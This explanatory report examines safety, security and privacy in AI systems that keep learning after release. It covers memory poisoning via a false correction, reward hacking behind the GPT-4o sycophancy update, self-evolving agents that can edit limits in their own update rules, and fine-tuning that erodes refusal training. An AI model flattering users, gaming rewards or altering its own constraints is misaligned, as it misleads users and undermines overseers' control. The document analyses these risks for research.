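# Safety, security and privacy in adaptive and autonomous machine learning systems

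## What are adaptive and autonomous learning systems, and what do safety, security and privacy mean for them?

An adaptive system is a machine learning system whose behaviour changes after release because it learns from new data or experience. Some adaptive systems also choose when to update, what to learn from, or which part of themselves to change, which is called autonomous learning. Examples already in use range from models that predict when factory machines will need repair to chatbots that keep notes on their users. Such systems can stay useful as the world changes, but they can also pick up errors, unwanted behaviour and people's private information. The version people use may also differ from the one tested before release.

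### The frozen model and the update rule

A machine learning model turns inputs into outputs using a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training adjusts these numbers until the outputs are good enough. Adaptive systems are usually compared with frozen models, whose weights stay fixed after training. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), an essay from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative at the University of Oxford, describes the standard life cycle as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Because the weights don't change after freezing, evaluators test the same model that people will use. Developers do release new versions, but they train each one before release, and it doesn't learn while people use it.

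*Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) defines a frozen system more exactly as one that has the same probability distribution over outputs for a given input, no matter who asks or when. Its answers may still vary, since a language model draws each reply at random from that distribution.

For a system that keeps learning, the odds do move, and a single general rule covers how:

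next state = U(current state, input, output, feedback)

or, in symbols, zₜ₊₁ = U(zₜ, xₜ, yₜ, rₜ). The state z is everything inside the system that bears on its next answer: weights, stored memories, the text of the conversation so far, tools and settings. The input x is whatever arrives from outside, such as a question or a camera image. The output y is the system's response, which depends on both z and x. The feedback r is what comes back afterwards, perhaps a score, a correction, or the plain fact that a user deleted the suggested text. U is the update rule, the procedure that turns all of this into the next state. In a frozen system U simply returns the state unchanged.

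A program that predicts delivery times might have a single number as its whole state, say 30 minutes. A customer places an order (input), the program predicts 30 minutes (output), and the delivery takes 40 (feedback). If U moves the state a tenth of the way towards the observed time, the next estimate is 31. After ten 40-minute deliveries, the estimate is about 36.5, although nobody has edited the program.

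In real systems, outputs can also influence the inputs that follow. If the longer estimates put off customers in distant streets, the program then receives data mostly from short trips and learns from those. Pacchiardi and colleagues also point out that copies of one released system become different from each other as they meet different users and tasks. They describe each copy by its capabilities (what it can do) and its propensities (what it tends to do), and call the path of these over time a behavioural trajectory. They want evaluators to study this trajectory instead of a snapshot from the day of release.

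### Four levels of adaptation

Pacchiardi and colleagues sort systems by which part of the state can change and how long the change lasts. The lowest category is the frozen system. For example, a company might run a downloaded language model over its invoices, with one request per invoice and no history or memory. The model that processes the ten-thousandth invoice is exactly the same as the one that processed the first.

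A language model can also adapt through in-context learning. Before each reply, it reads a stretch of text called its context window, which in a chat includes the earlier turns. If someone asks ChatGPT for metric units at the start of a conversation, it will still use them ten replies later because the request is still in the context window. The model's weights do not change, and the adaptation ends when the session does.

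Storage-based learning carries information between sessions in an external store, again with fixed weights. ChatGPT's memory is the most familiar example. As OpenAI's *Dreaming* recounts, the feature began in April 2024 as a list of notes that the system wrote during conversations, usually on a strong cue such as "remember that I'm travelling in July". In April 2025, the company added a background process that reviews past chats and writes memories without being asked, and in 2026 it rebuilt the whole memory system around that process. The process also updates stored memories. For example, it changes a note that the user is going to Singapore in July to say that the user went, once the trip is over.

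Parameter-based learning changes a system's parameters in response to experience after release. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how the company Cursor does this with Composer, its coding model. Cursor collects billions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process) from users' sessions, converts users' reactions into reward signals, adjusts all the model's parameters, tests the new version, and releases it if nothing is significantly worse. The cycle takes about five hours. In a comparison on live traffic, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28% and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

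Composer is arguably a borderline case. Each version is frozen for the few hours it serves, and Pacchiardi and colleagues do not focus on a provider's ordinary new releases. But Composer is updated several times a day from users' live reactions, which looks much more like continuous learning than like an annual release. A user who comes back after a week gets a model that many thousands of other users have helped to change.

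One system may use several of these levels. They differ most in how easily somebody can undo a change. The Oxford essay contrasts deleting a harmful document from a store, which is simple, with removing a harmful pattern from weights, which nobody knows how to do reliably. A developer can restore an older copy of the weights, but this loses everything the system has learned since. Storage and parameters can be separate for each user or shared by all, and a mistake in a shared store affects every user.

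### Families of learning system

Researchers work on adaptive systems under several names. The names overlap, mostly because each field grew up around its own problem.

Continual learning is learning from a stream of data or tasks over time without retraining from scratch. Its classical obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, which Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Continual Learning in Transition*. Weight changes that help with a new task can sharply degrade performance on earlier ones, whose data the system can no longer fully revisit. In *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, Feuerriegel (2026) tested continual learning methods on Bosch maintenance data spanning 25 product configurations and five years. Cost-related indicators were more than 40% lower than with the alternatives.

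Test-time adaptation adjusts a model to the unlabelled inputs it receives while in use. For example, a road-sign classifier trained on clear-weather photographs might recompute its internal averages from the foggy images it receives. Hou and colleagues distinguish this from extra computation on a single query, such as sampling several answers and choosing one, which usually leaves the system unchanged.

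In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a reward, and shifts towards actions that earn more reward over time. Developers of coding models mostly train them this way in simulated environments before release and then freeze them, but Composer's developers train it with live users.

Federated learning spreads training over many devices or institutions. Each phone or hospital trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the parameter changes to a central server, which averages them into a shared model. The raw data stays on the phone or at the hospital, but the parameter changes can still carry information about it.

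Automated machine learning, or AutoML, uses a search program to make choices that an engineer would otherwise make, such as the type of model, its size and how fast it learns. The search usually runs once and produces an ordinary frozen model. It becomes part of an adaptive system when a company keeps repeating the search on new data and deploys whichever model scores best.

Self-evolving agents are the newest family. An AI agent is a system that takes actions, such as running commands or browsing websites. A self-evolving agent also uses its experience to change its own weights, memory, skills, tools or workflow, and these changes last across sessions. For example, Voyager, a research agent that plays Minecraft, writes small programs for tasks it has worked out how to do and saves them for reuse.

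### Adaptation and autonomy

Discussions of self-evolving agents often treat adaptation and autonomy together, but it helps to distinguish whether a system changes (adaptation) from who decides that it should (autonomy).

*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) sets three conditions for a self-evolving agent. Some signal of success must guide the changes, the changes must persist across sessions, and the agent must control when to evolve and what to modify without a person approving each step. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that developers tuned on human preferences, meets the first two conditions but not the third, because people controlled the process. An agent that appends every interaction to a store meets the second and third, but no signal of success guides its changes. Reflexion, an agent that writes itself a critique after a failed attempt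 and consults it later, meets all three.

The same paper lists ChatGPT as a static agent that meets none of them. That is right for a chat model on its own, but it doesn't fit easily with the background memory OpenAI now describes, which persists and doesn't need approval for each note. Whether a signal of success steers that memory is still debatable.

Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents*, also define self-evolution by the "locus of autonomy", but they reject a strict cut-off. They treat full autonomy as an aspiration and place existing systems on a range from early forms of feedback-driven improvement to agents that diagnose and rebuild themselves. This gradual view seems more useful for safety, because an append-only memory can carry a bad lesson forward even though it fails the strict test.

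How much a system adapts also does not show how autonomous it is. Composer's weights change several times a day, but Cursor's engineers chose the reward, the schedule and the tests that a new version must pass. ChatGPT's memory feature does not change its weights, but software selects what to remember about each person. At the far end of the range are agents such as Gödel Agent, a research system that rewrites its own code. Lin and colleagues observe that parts of the update rule U belong to the state in such systems, so U can change U. The system can then edit a limit that a designer placed inside the rule.

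### Safety, security and privacy

Safety is freedom from unacceptable harm, including harm that no attacker intends. Fearnley and Habli argue in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* that "safety" in AI has expanded beyond its meaning in safety science, the study of accidents and hazards, to include both less severe problems and entirely new kinds of problems. If every unwelcome output counted as a safety failure, the term would not distinguish safety failures from other faults, so this report reserves it for unacceptable harm.

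Security means preventing a deliberate attacker from reading information without authorisation (confidentiality), tampering with the system (integrity) or stopping it from working (availability). *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) distinguishes the two fields by intent, with safety covering unintentional failures and security covering adversarial actions. Intent matters because it changes which defences work. A checksum, a short number sent with a message, exposes accidental corruption on a noisy line, but a person who alters the message on purpose can recompute the checksum too. The two fields still overlap, since an attack that causes a machine to injure someone is a failure of both security and safety.

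Privacy means limits on what a system reveals or retains about the people whose data it uses. Differential privacy, the best-known formal version, bounds how much one person's data can change the probability of any output. A system can reveal less without retaining less. For example, according to OpenAI's help pages, the option "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT refer to a fact less often but does not delete the original source. Privacy overlaps with confidentiality, but it can fail without an attacker, as when a system repeats to one colleague what another told it.

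A hypothetical office assistant that learns from staff corrections shows how safety, security and privacy overlap. Staff at a company with a warehouse share the assistant and ask it practical questions. An employee with epilepsy asks where to send a medical form for the company nurse, who uses it to keep people off dangerous work. The assistant gives the nurse's address. Somebody replies that the address has changed and supplies another, which the assistant writes into its shared memory and gives to everyone who asks from then on. In the terms of the update rule, the question is the input, the old address is the output, the correction is the feedback, and the state has changed by one line.

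Now suppose the correction came from a payroll clerk who, in good faith, gave the address of a mailbox the company had closed. The nurse never receives the forms, so the employee with epilepsy works on a ladder and falls. This is a failure of safety alone, because nobody attacked the system or read a form they should not have read.

Suppose instead that the clerk mistakenly gave the address of a departmental mailing list. The nurse still sees nothing and the employee still falls, but forty colleagues also read the medical details. Safety and privacy have both failed, again without an attacker.

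In a third version, an outsider takes over a staff account and gives the assistant an address of their own. Tampering with what the assistant tells people breaches integrity, so this is a security failure. The forms go to a stranger, and the nurse is as unaware as before. Safety, security and privacy have all failed, yet the assistant has undergone the same kind of change as it did with the clerk, since one stored line contains a wrong address. Inspecting that line would not reveal which version of events produced it.

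The level of adaptation affects how the error can be corrected. With storage-based learning, an administrator who notices the error can delete the stored line, though the forms have already gone. If the company had instead used the correction to adjust the assistant's weights, the administrator could not remove the error by deleting a line.

### Threat models

A claim that a system is secure means little without a description of the attacker. A threat model describes what the attacker wants, knows and can change. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classifies attacks on machine learning similarly, by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and by the stage of the system's life when the attack occurs. In a presentation of the NIST scheme, Vassilev lists the goals as disrupting access to the model, making its output incorrect, and learning about its training data.

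*Security and Privacy of AI* (Cavallaro and De Cristofaro, 2023) places attackers on a scale from zero to perfect knowledge. An attacker with perfect knowledge has information about the model's workings or its original training data. One with zero knowledge can only send inputs and observe outputs, and many realistic attackers fall in between. The paper also distinguishes passive attackers, who observe and draw inferences, from active ones, who interfere.

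A threat model for the office assistant might describe an attacker who wants employees' medical forms. The attacker knows that the assistant accepts corrections but knows nothing about its weights. They control one ordinary staff account and can type anything an employee could, but they cannot open the memory store directly. A dishonest administrator could open it, so that case needs a separate threat model.

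Cavallaro and De Cristofaro also distinguish between the training phase, when an attacker may alter the data a model learns from, and the inference phase, when the attacker can only craft inputs to the finished model or study its responses. This distinction holds for a frozen model but not for the office assistant, because the false correction arrives during ordinary use and the system also learns from it. The threat model of an adaptive system therefore has to cover every channel that feeds U after release, who can write to each one, and how long a change lasts.

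## Has performance really received more attention, and why?

Machine learning researchers have paid more attention to performance than to safety, security or privacy. The size of the gap depends on what is counted, and the large counts do not separate adaptive systems from frozen ones. The evidence on adaptive systems comes from reviews of particular subfields, which mostly find the same imbalance but are smaller and often older than the large counts. The reasons for the imbalance are much less certain than its existence.

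### Counting values and counting papers

*The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2021) provides the most direct evidence about performance. It records which qualities were presented as good in 100 highly cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. Performance was the value that the papers upheld most often, while about 1% of them discussed possible negative effects. Birhane's thesis, *Automating Ambiguity* (2022), explains that the team chose highly cited papers because they both reflect and shape what a field values. The team annotated more than 3,500 sentences, and two people read 40% of the papers independently. Their agreement was 0.61 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

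The study measures what authors praised in influential papers, not how they spent their time, and all of the papers predate today's chatbots. But it does measure performance, whereas later counts measure only safety. A safety share of 5% in those counts does not mean a performance share of 95%, because the remainder also includes theory, datasets and scientific applications.

The broadest of these counts comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University. Its staff labelled a sample of articles by hand, built a classifier from the labels, and ran it on all the English-language AI articles in a large database. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* reported about 30,000 safety articles from 2017 to 2022, or 2% of AI research. The next update, *Still a drop in the bucket*, reported about 45,000 from 2018 to 2023. Safety research grew by 312% over that period,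 but its share was still about 2% because the rest of AI research grew too.

ETO has since extended its data to 2024, and the newer figures allow a rough estimate of safety's share of AI research. ETO lists 11,829 safety articles with American authors for 2019 to 2024, or 21% of the world total, which implies about 56,000 safety articles worldwide. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* reports nearly 200,000 articles on AI and medicine, or roughly 10% of AI research, which implies about two million AI articles. Safety's share would then be a little under 3%. ETO rounds these percentages, so the apparent rise from 2% may not be real.

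The share of papers about safety is higher at the leading conferences and has risen much faster there. A 2026 count covers all 55,794 papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS since 2019, except those at NeurIPS 2026, which had not yet taken place. A language model classified each paper as mainly about safety or not, based on its title and abstract. The share mainly about safety rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026.

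*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) classified 69,290 papers from ten conferences, including some on language processing and AI ethics. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020, or 0.5% of that year's papers, to 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4%. A language model first picked out possible safety papers, and a longer second pass removed those in which safety was only a minor topic. When Silva and Oduro repeated the work with a model from another company, the two models agreed on 98% of the first-pass decisions. Agreement was much lower on whether safety was central to a paper, with a kappa of 0.46. The exact share is therefore uncertain, but the trend is more secure because the counts from both passes rose together.

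The two conference counts give similar results, but they confirm each other less than independent counts would. They share three conferences, both rely on DeepSeek models, and both sort papers into almost the same four classes: safety, ethics, reliability and everything else. If that scheme misclassifies some kind of paper, both counts will contain the same error.

### What the definitions leave out

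ETO defines AI safety research broadly, as any research focused on making AI systems do their intended job in real conditions with few harmful side effects. This includes work on robustness, explainability and bias, but not most research on privacy-preserving machine learning.

Silva and Oduro define safety much more narrowly, as the alignment, interpretation and security of highly capable systems. They place privacy-preserving learning under ethics, but count attacks that extract training data from large language models as safety. They also count attacks that make a chatbot misbehave as safety, but classify attacks that make a small image classifier misread a road sign as reliability. A paper on how hospitals can train a shared model without exposing patients would therefore count as ethics, and a paper on keeping a road-sign classifier accurate as it adapts to fog would count as reliability.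 Neither would add to the 6.4%, although both would be central to the safety and privacy of adaptive systems.

Silva and Oduro chose this definition to find out whose harms it leaves out, because leading AI companies use something close to it in their safety policies. But the choice greatly affects the numbers. Their data contain 949 papers mainly about privacy, compared with 2,182 on safety. Adding the privacy papers would raise the share for the whole period from 3.1% to 4.5%.

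The effect is still larger in a comparison with *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025), which classified many of the same papers using a definition of safety that includes robustness, uncertainty and verification. Silva and Oduro matched 1,882 of the papers that Roytburg and Miller called safety research. Under Silva and Oduro's own scheme, only 27% of these were safety papers, while 31% were reliability papers, 32% general machine learning and 10% ethics.

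The conference counts also omit the main security and privacy conferences, such as USENIX Security and the Privacy Enhancing Technologies Symposium, where researchers publish much of their work on attacks and data leaks. ETO now has separate pages for adversarial machine learning and for AI and information privacy, but these topics overlap with safety, so adding the totals would count some papers twice. The published shares are best read as figures for safety in a particular sense, and they understate the combined attention that safety, security and privacy receive.

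### Evidence on adaptive systems

Reviews of subfields are more relevant. In *Applying Machine Learning in Self-Adaptive Systems*, Gheibi, Weyns and Quin (2021) reviewed research on software that monitors itself and adjusts its own settings, such as a cloud service that adds servers when traffic rises. They screened 6,709 papers and kept 109 that used machine learning for this purpose. Of these, 44 aimed to improve qualities such as response time and reliability, 37 to balance quality against computing resources, 15 to balance quality against cost, and 10 to allocate resources better. Only 3 aimed to protect a system against cyber threats.

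Gheibi and colleagues also found just two papers that used adversarial learning, which they call "understudied". They treat adversarial learning as a technique that a designer can use, and the three security papers use learning to detect intruders, so neither figure measures how many researchers had studied attacks on the learning component itself. Reliability, which is close to safety, is also among the aims of the largest group. It may be more telling that only 21 of the 109 papers discussed open challenges. Three of those raised the effect of learning on a system's later decisions, and one raised the lack of guarantees on what the learning component produces.

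Most work on continual learning has addressed catastrophic forgetting. In *Susceptibility of Continual Learning Against Adversarial Attacks*, Khan, Zaidi and colleagues (2022) described robustness and the security of learned tasks as "relatively unexplored". They tested continual learning methods against adversarial attacks, which alter an input so that a model misclassifies it, in the three standard settings, where a model encounters new tasks, new conditions or new classes of object over time. In every setting, the attacks could cause errors on any class, whether the model had learned it recently or long before. The experiments show a real weakness, but the claim of neglect is less reliable because authors introducing a topic have an obvious reason to call it neglected.

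Gao and colleagues reported in July 2025 that no benchmark tracked the safety of self-evolving agents over a long period of self-modification. Researchers could measure how often an agent behaved safely or leaked information at a given moment, but had no standard way to test whether risks built up as it learned.

In *Is the Rush to Machine Learning Jeopardizing Safety?*, Askarpour, Wassyng and colleagues (2021) tested the claim that safety has been neglected. They studied machine learning in safety-critical systems, such as vehicles and robots, whether or not those systems keep learning. They expected to find many papers that put machine learning into such systems and few that examined whether the result was safe. For 2015 to 2020, they found 38 papers of the first kind and 36 of the second. Another 74 papers used machine learning as a tool for analysing safety.

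Askarpour and colleagues doubted this near-tie because their search required a word such as "safety" or "risk" in a paper's title, and engineers who build car parts may not use one. When they searched two transport conferences for machine learning terms alone, they found a large gap. The IEEE Intelligent Vehicles Symposium had published no papers on the safety of machine learning components in the period, and the other conference had published only a couple. They concluded that their original suspicion would have been right before 2020, and that the gap was closing in many fields but remained wide in the automotive field.

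### Why performance might come first

A common explanation is that performance is easier to score. A benchmark combines a dataset with a metric, so anyone can compare two models on the same task. A developer could test the office assistant from the previous section on 500 questions with known answers in an afternoon. It is harder to test whether the assistant will one day send a medical form to a stranger, because that depends on a correction that nobody has typed yet.

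LaCroix and Luccioni (2022), in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, go further and argue that no benchmark can measure whether a system is ethical, which for them includes whether it is safe. Their main reasons are that ethical tasks are rarely well defined and that people's values differ. The argument is strong against a single score for ethical behaviour but weaker against a test for one specified harm, such as whether an agent reveals a password. Gao and colleagues list several measures of this kind, including one that credits an agent for completing a task only if it also followed the rules.

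*Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) notes that the most widely used agent benchmarks score only the final outcome, so an agent loses no points for a solution that works but is unsafe. A developer who picks the highest scorer may therefore pick an unsafe one. This is good evidence about how the benchmarks work, but it does not show that scoring draws researchers away from safety.

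In Silva and Oduro's sample, about 94% of safety papers use automated metrics, compared with 69% of ethics papers, so safety researchers can evidently find many things to measure. The need for measurable results may instead influence which safety questions they choose. Interpretability (the study of how models work inside), red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and alignment training make up 72% of the safety papers. Only 0.8% draw on evidence from deployment, which is when adaptive systems develop their faults.

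Another explanation is that academic careers reward work on performance. If so, safety articles should attract fewer citations, but ETO found that they averaged 28, compared with 16 for AI articles in general. A few famous papers can greatly raise an average, and citations are only one kind of reward. Acceptance rates would be a better test, but they can't be calculated from the conference counts, which include only accepted papers. Still, the citation figures count against the simple claim that safety research isn't rewarded.

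The commercial explanation is harder to test. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) argue in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* that companies have financial reasons not to study or publicise faults in products they sell. Of the 9,439 generative AI papers they examined from five leading AI companies and six American universities, 1,178 concerned safety and reliability. Only 4% of the companies' papers dealt with high-stakes issues in deployment, such as medical and financial uses, misinformation and persuasion.

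However, the figure for universities was only 6%. If commercial pressure were the main cause, that figure should have been much higher, because universities do not sell the products. Strauss and colleagues offer a reason that fits both groups better. Companies keep the usage logs and incident reports from their systems, so academics cannot study deployed products closely. This problem is probably worse for adaptive systems, because an outsider would need to see how one copy of a system had changed over months of use.

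Published papers are also a poor guide to what companies work on. Finke's *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* used a language model to classify the titles of research published by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It found that safety's share was rising at OpenAI and falling at Anthropic. Commenters objected that the analysis had missed a separate website where Anthropic posts alignment research. They also pointed out that the companies publish little of their work on making language models more capable, so safety makes up a larger share of their published research than of all their research. Commercial incentives may well matter a great deal, but counting publications cannot show how much.

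Those explanations apply to AI in general. Stephanie Chan offers one specific to adaptive systems in *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, a 2025 keynote at a conference on lifelong learning. Chan argues that many methods for evaluating and aligning models assume "a single static base model". For example, developers commonly use human or AI feedback to train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but the model may stop refusing them if it goes on learning from its users.

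This could explain how safety research grew so quickly without doing much for adaptive systems. New researchers inherit tools, datasets and habits that suit frozen models, and will find it easier to publish with them. The missing benchmark that Gao and colleagues describe is consistent with this explanation. But Chan offers an expert's argument rather than a count of methods, and it doesn't explain why researchers built their methods for frozen models in the first place. Presumably they did so because companies were releasing frozen models.

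The effort of testing may add to the problem, since an adaptive system may need new safety tests after every update. Developers often get performance signals without extra work, as Composer's developers do from its users. Harm may go unnoticed, as when the office assistant directs forms to a closed mailbox. This difference plausibly influences research as well as product development, but none of the counts above tests that.

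Researchers have at least partly measured one possible explanation, the separation of research communities. Roytburg and Miller mapped co-authorship among safety and ethics researchers at twelve conferences. They found that 83% of collaborations stayed within one group, significantly more than in randomised versions of the same network, and that just 5% of papers supplied more than 85% of the links between the groups. But by their keyword scores, 51% of researchers with at least two papers had used the vocabulary of both fields. The separation is real, but the two groups are less distinct than one might infer from the 83% figure.

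The more important divide for adaptive systems is between people who build learning methods and people who attack or assess them, though the evidence for it is thinner. *Continual Learning for Smart City* (2024) asks security researchers to define better criteria for evaluating attacks, and asks continual learning researchers to work out how models can learn securely. It assumes the two groups are separate but doesn't measure how separate they are. The transport conferences that Askarpour and colleagues searched are a more concrete example, because engineers there discussed machine learning for six years but presented hardly any papers on its safety. This pattern isn't universal, since about 97% of the safety papers in Silva and Oduro's sample appeared at general machine learning and language conferences, alongside the work on performance.

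Finally, the people who gain from better performance are often not the people harmed when something goes wrong. A company that installs the office assistant saves staff time, but the employee with epilepsy falls from the ladder. Economists call this an externality and expect firms to spend too little on preventing it unless the law makes them pay. Lawsuits do shift some of the cost back to firms. Strauss and colleagues mention nearly 30 copyright suits against AI developers, as well as claims that companion chatbots encouraged teenagers to harm themselves.

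Silva and Oduro found that only 11% of safety abstracts mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics abstracts, and that none of the 2,182 safety abstracts names Black communities. Several papers found that safety measures such as filters for toxic language and methods for making models less toxic disadvantaged speakers of African American English, but presented this as an ethics problem. Silva and Oduro conclude that the field decides what counts as a catastrophe according to who would suffer it. Their figures show that safety researchers seldom write about particular groups of people. It is plausible that researchers or companies neglect safety because the harm falls on others, but that is a separate claim, which the figures do not establish.

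### The case for waiting

Low attention to safety may be reasonable. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* (2024) reported ETO's 2% figure but also gave the counterargument that 30,000 safety papers is a lot for such a young technology. Few people had probably written about car safety before Ford began selling the Model T. Researchers may also need to build advanced systems before they can learn how to protect people from them.

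This argument is stronger for adaptive systems than for AI in general. ChatGPT's memory dates only from 2024, so a researcher who wanted to study its failures in 2019 would have had to guess what it would look like. There is also some evidence that researchers study systems more once people are using them. In Silva and Oduro's count, safety papers rose from 160 in 2023 to 580 in 2024, soon after chatbots reached the general public. Work on attacking and constraining language models grew fastest, while agent foundations, the most theoretical topic, fell from 18% of safety papers in 2020 to less than 1% in 2025.

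The history of the car also suggests that waiting can do harm. The Model T went on sale in 1908, but the United States did not pass a national law on vehicle safety standards until 1966. Not all adaptive systems are new, either. Spam filters were learning from users' reports long before ChatGPT existed, and spammers were already changing their wording to get past them. Waiting is also riskier when a mistake is hard to reverse, so it is easier to justify for systems that only take notes than for those that change their own weights.

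Researchers now seem to be catching up. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that there were about 620 full-time equivalent technical AI safety researchers in 2025, well above the 484 that an earlier model had predicted. This figure comes from a list of organisations that work on AI safety, so it would probably miss a hospital engineer who makes a shared model more private. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a survey from October 2026, is more relevant here and includes several tests that did not exist when Gao and colleagues wrote. One, SkillMisevo-Bench, has an agent write its own skills and then checks what carries over into a clean session. Another, HarnessSafe, traces the path from something an agent has stored to a confirmed safety violation.

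These tests begin to fill the gap that Gao and colleagues described, though they check what carries over into another session and do not yet track months of learning. More safety research would not necessarily narrow the difference in attention between safety and performance. ETO's figures for AI as a whole show that safety research can quadruple in five years without gaining share, and the same could happen here if developers build self-evolving agents as fast as researchers learn to test them.

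## How can a system that keeps learning become unsafe without an attacker?

An adaptive system can become unsafe without an attacker because its updates reinforce whatever the feedback favours, and feedback rarely covers everything that matters. The system may learn from data distorted by its own mistakes, or optimise a score that only roughly matches what people want. It may also do harm by trying actions whose results it cannot predict, or lose its safety training while learning something unrelated. Researchers have produced several of these failures in experimental agents, and at least one has occurred in a widely used product.

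### Feedback loops

A feedback loop forms when a system's outputs shape the data it learns from next. An error in the system's state can then produce evidence that seems to confirm the error.

Suppose a city uses a learning program to decide which restaurants to inspect. In each of the city's two districts, one restaurant in ten breaks the hygiene rules. By chance, the early records contain six violations in the north and four in the south. If the program sends all 20 of each week's inspections to the district with more recorded violations, inspectors will find about two more violations a week in the north and none in the south. After ten weeks, the records will show roughly 26 violations in the north and still only four in the south.

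A more cautious program might divide the visits in proportion to past violations, with 12 in the north and 8 in the south. Inspectors would then find an average of 1.2 violations in the north and 0.8 in the south, so the expected split would stay at 60 to 40 however much data the program collected. Checking the program's success rate would not reveal the error, because inspectors would keep finding violations where the program sent them. Diners in the south would get less protection than they should.

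Language models can also learn from their own outputs. Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to training for a "Nerdy" personality, which rewarded a playful style. Some of the rewarded answers happened to mention goblins, so the models mentioned them more often, and later training that reused the models' answers could reinforce the habit. The rewards applied only to the Nerdy personality, yet mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion in answers without it. A more harmful habit, such as playing down a drug's side effects, could presumably spread in the same way.

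### Proxies and the GPT-4o update

People want honest and useful answers, but a training program cannot measure either quality directly. It uses a proxy, a measurable stand-in such as a user's rating. Honest and useful answers usually get high ratings, but training reinforces whatever scores highest, including answers that people rate well for the wrong reasons. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system learns to score well in a way that defeats the purpose of the score.

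The best-documented case in a deployed product is an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which OpenAI released and withdrew in April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Encouraging a distressed person to act on impulse could count as a safety failure in the sense used here, though flattery alone would not.

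OpenAI trains such a model by giving it prompts, rating its responses with several reward signals, and adjusting it to make highly rated responses more likely. The signals include correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and their relative weights affect how the model behaves. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

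A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.6 on users' ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.95. If only the primary signal counts, training favours the frank answer. If the two signals count equally, the same scores average 0.70 for the frank answer and 0.725 for the flattering one, so training favours flattery.

OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but no evaluation required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called wrong. The users' approval was weak evidence, since it came from much the same kind of judgement that had helped to cause the problem. In an earlier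 explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI also blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and too little regard for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the model's system prompt to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. At a rate of one every five hours, Composer could go through about nineteen updates in the four days between the start of OpenAI's release and the start of its withdrawal.

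The GPT-4o case is good evidence that user feedback can make a model's behaviour more harmful, though how much the thumbs ratings contributed is less clear. The update also changed how the model used memory and added fresher data, and OpenAI describes its account as an early assessment. The model was not learning autonomously, because people chose the signals and approved the release. A system that approved its own updates using the same measures would presumably have released this one too, with no testers to object.

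### Harmful exploration

In reinforcement learning, a system has to try actions before it can learn what they do. This is called exploration, and it would help the restaurant program, since a few random visits would eventually show that the two districts were alike. But some actions do harm the first time the system tries them.

A common rule is to take the best known action most of the time and a random one with a small probability, written ε (epsilon). Suppose a program that controls the heating in a care home makes 1,000 decisions a day and chooses at random in 1% of them, which is ten random actions a day. If one of its 50 possible settings is dangerous, such as turning off the heating on a freezing night, it will choose that setting at random about once every five days. Once the program learns that the setting is bad, it will stop choosing it deliberately but will still pick it at random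 just as often.

Designers can forbid settings they know to be dangerous and can reduce ε as the system learns. If the system trains only once, ε can fall to zero before release, but a system that must adapt to a changing building has to keep exploring, or it may miss settings that used to work badly and now work well. Simulation avoids the problem during ordinary training, but when a system learns after release, its exploration affects real people.

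Language models also explore, since they produce varied answers and training strengthens those that earn more reward. If a model that learns from live ratings tries a new way of answering medical questions, users will read any bad advice before they can give it a thumbs-down. Testing a new model on a small share of users, as OpenAI does before a full release, is also a form of exploration. It limits how many people a bad change affects, provided that the developers measure whatever the change made worse.

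### How new learning can erase safety training

A language model stores its learned refusal of harmful requests in the same weights as its other abilities, so later learning can weaken that refusal. This is a case of catastrophic forgetting in which the model forgets how to behave safely.

A little mathematics shows why. Let L_new measure the model's error on a new task and L_safe its error on safe behaviour. Each step of learning moves the weights θ a small distance η in the direction that most reduces L_new. The change in safety error is then approximately

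ΔL_safe ≈ −η (∇L_safe · ∇L_new)

where each ∇ is a gradient, the direction in which that error rises fastest. If the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, the product is positive and learning the task also makes the model safer. If they point in opposing directions, the product is negative and every step makes it less safe. The update rule does not include L_safe, so nothing in it pushes back. The new data need not contain anything harmful for this to happen.

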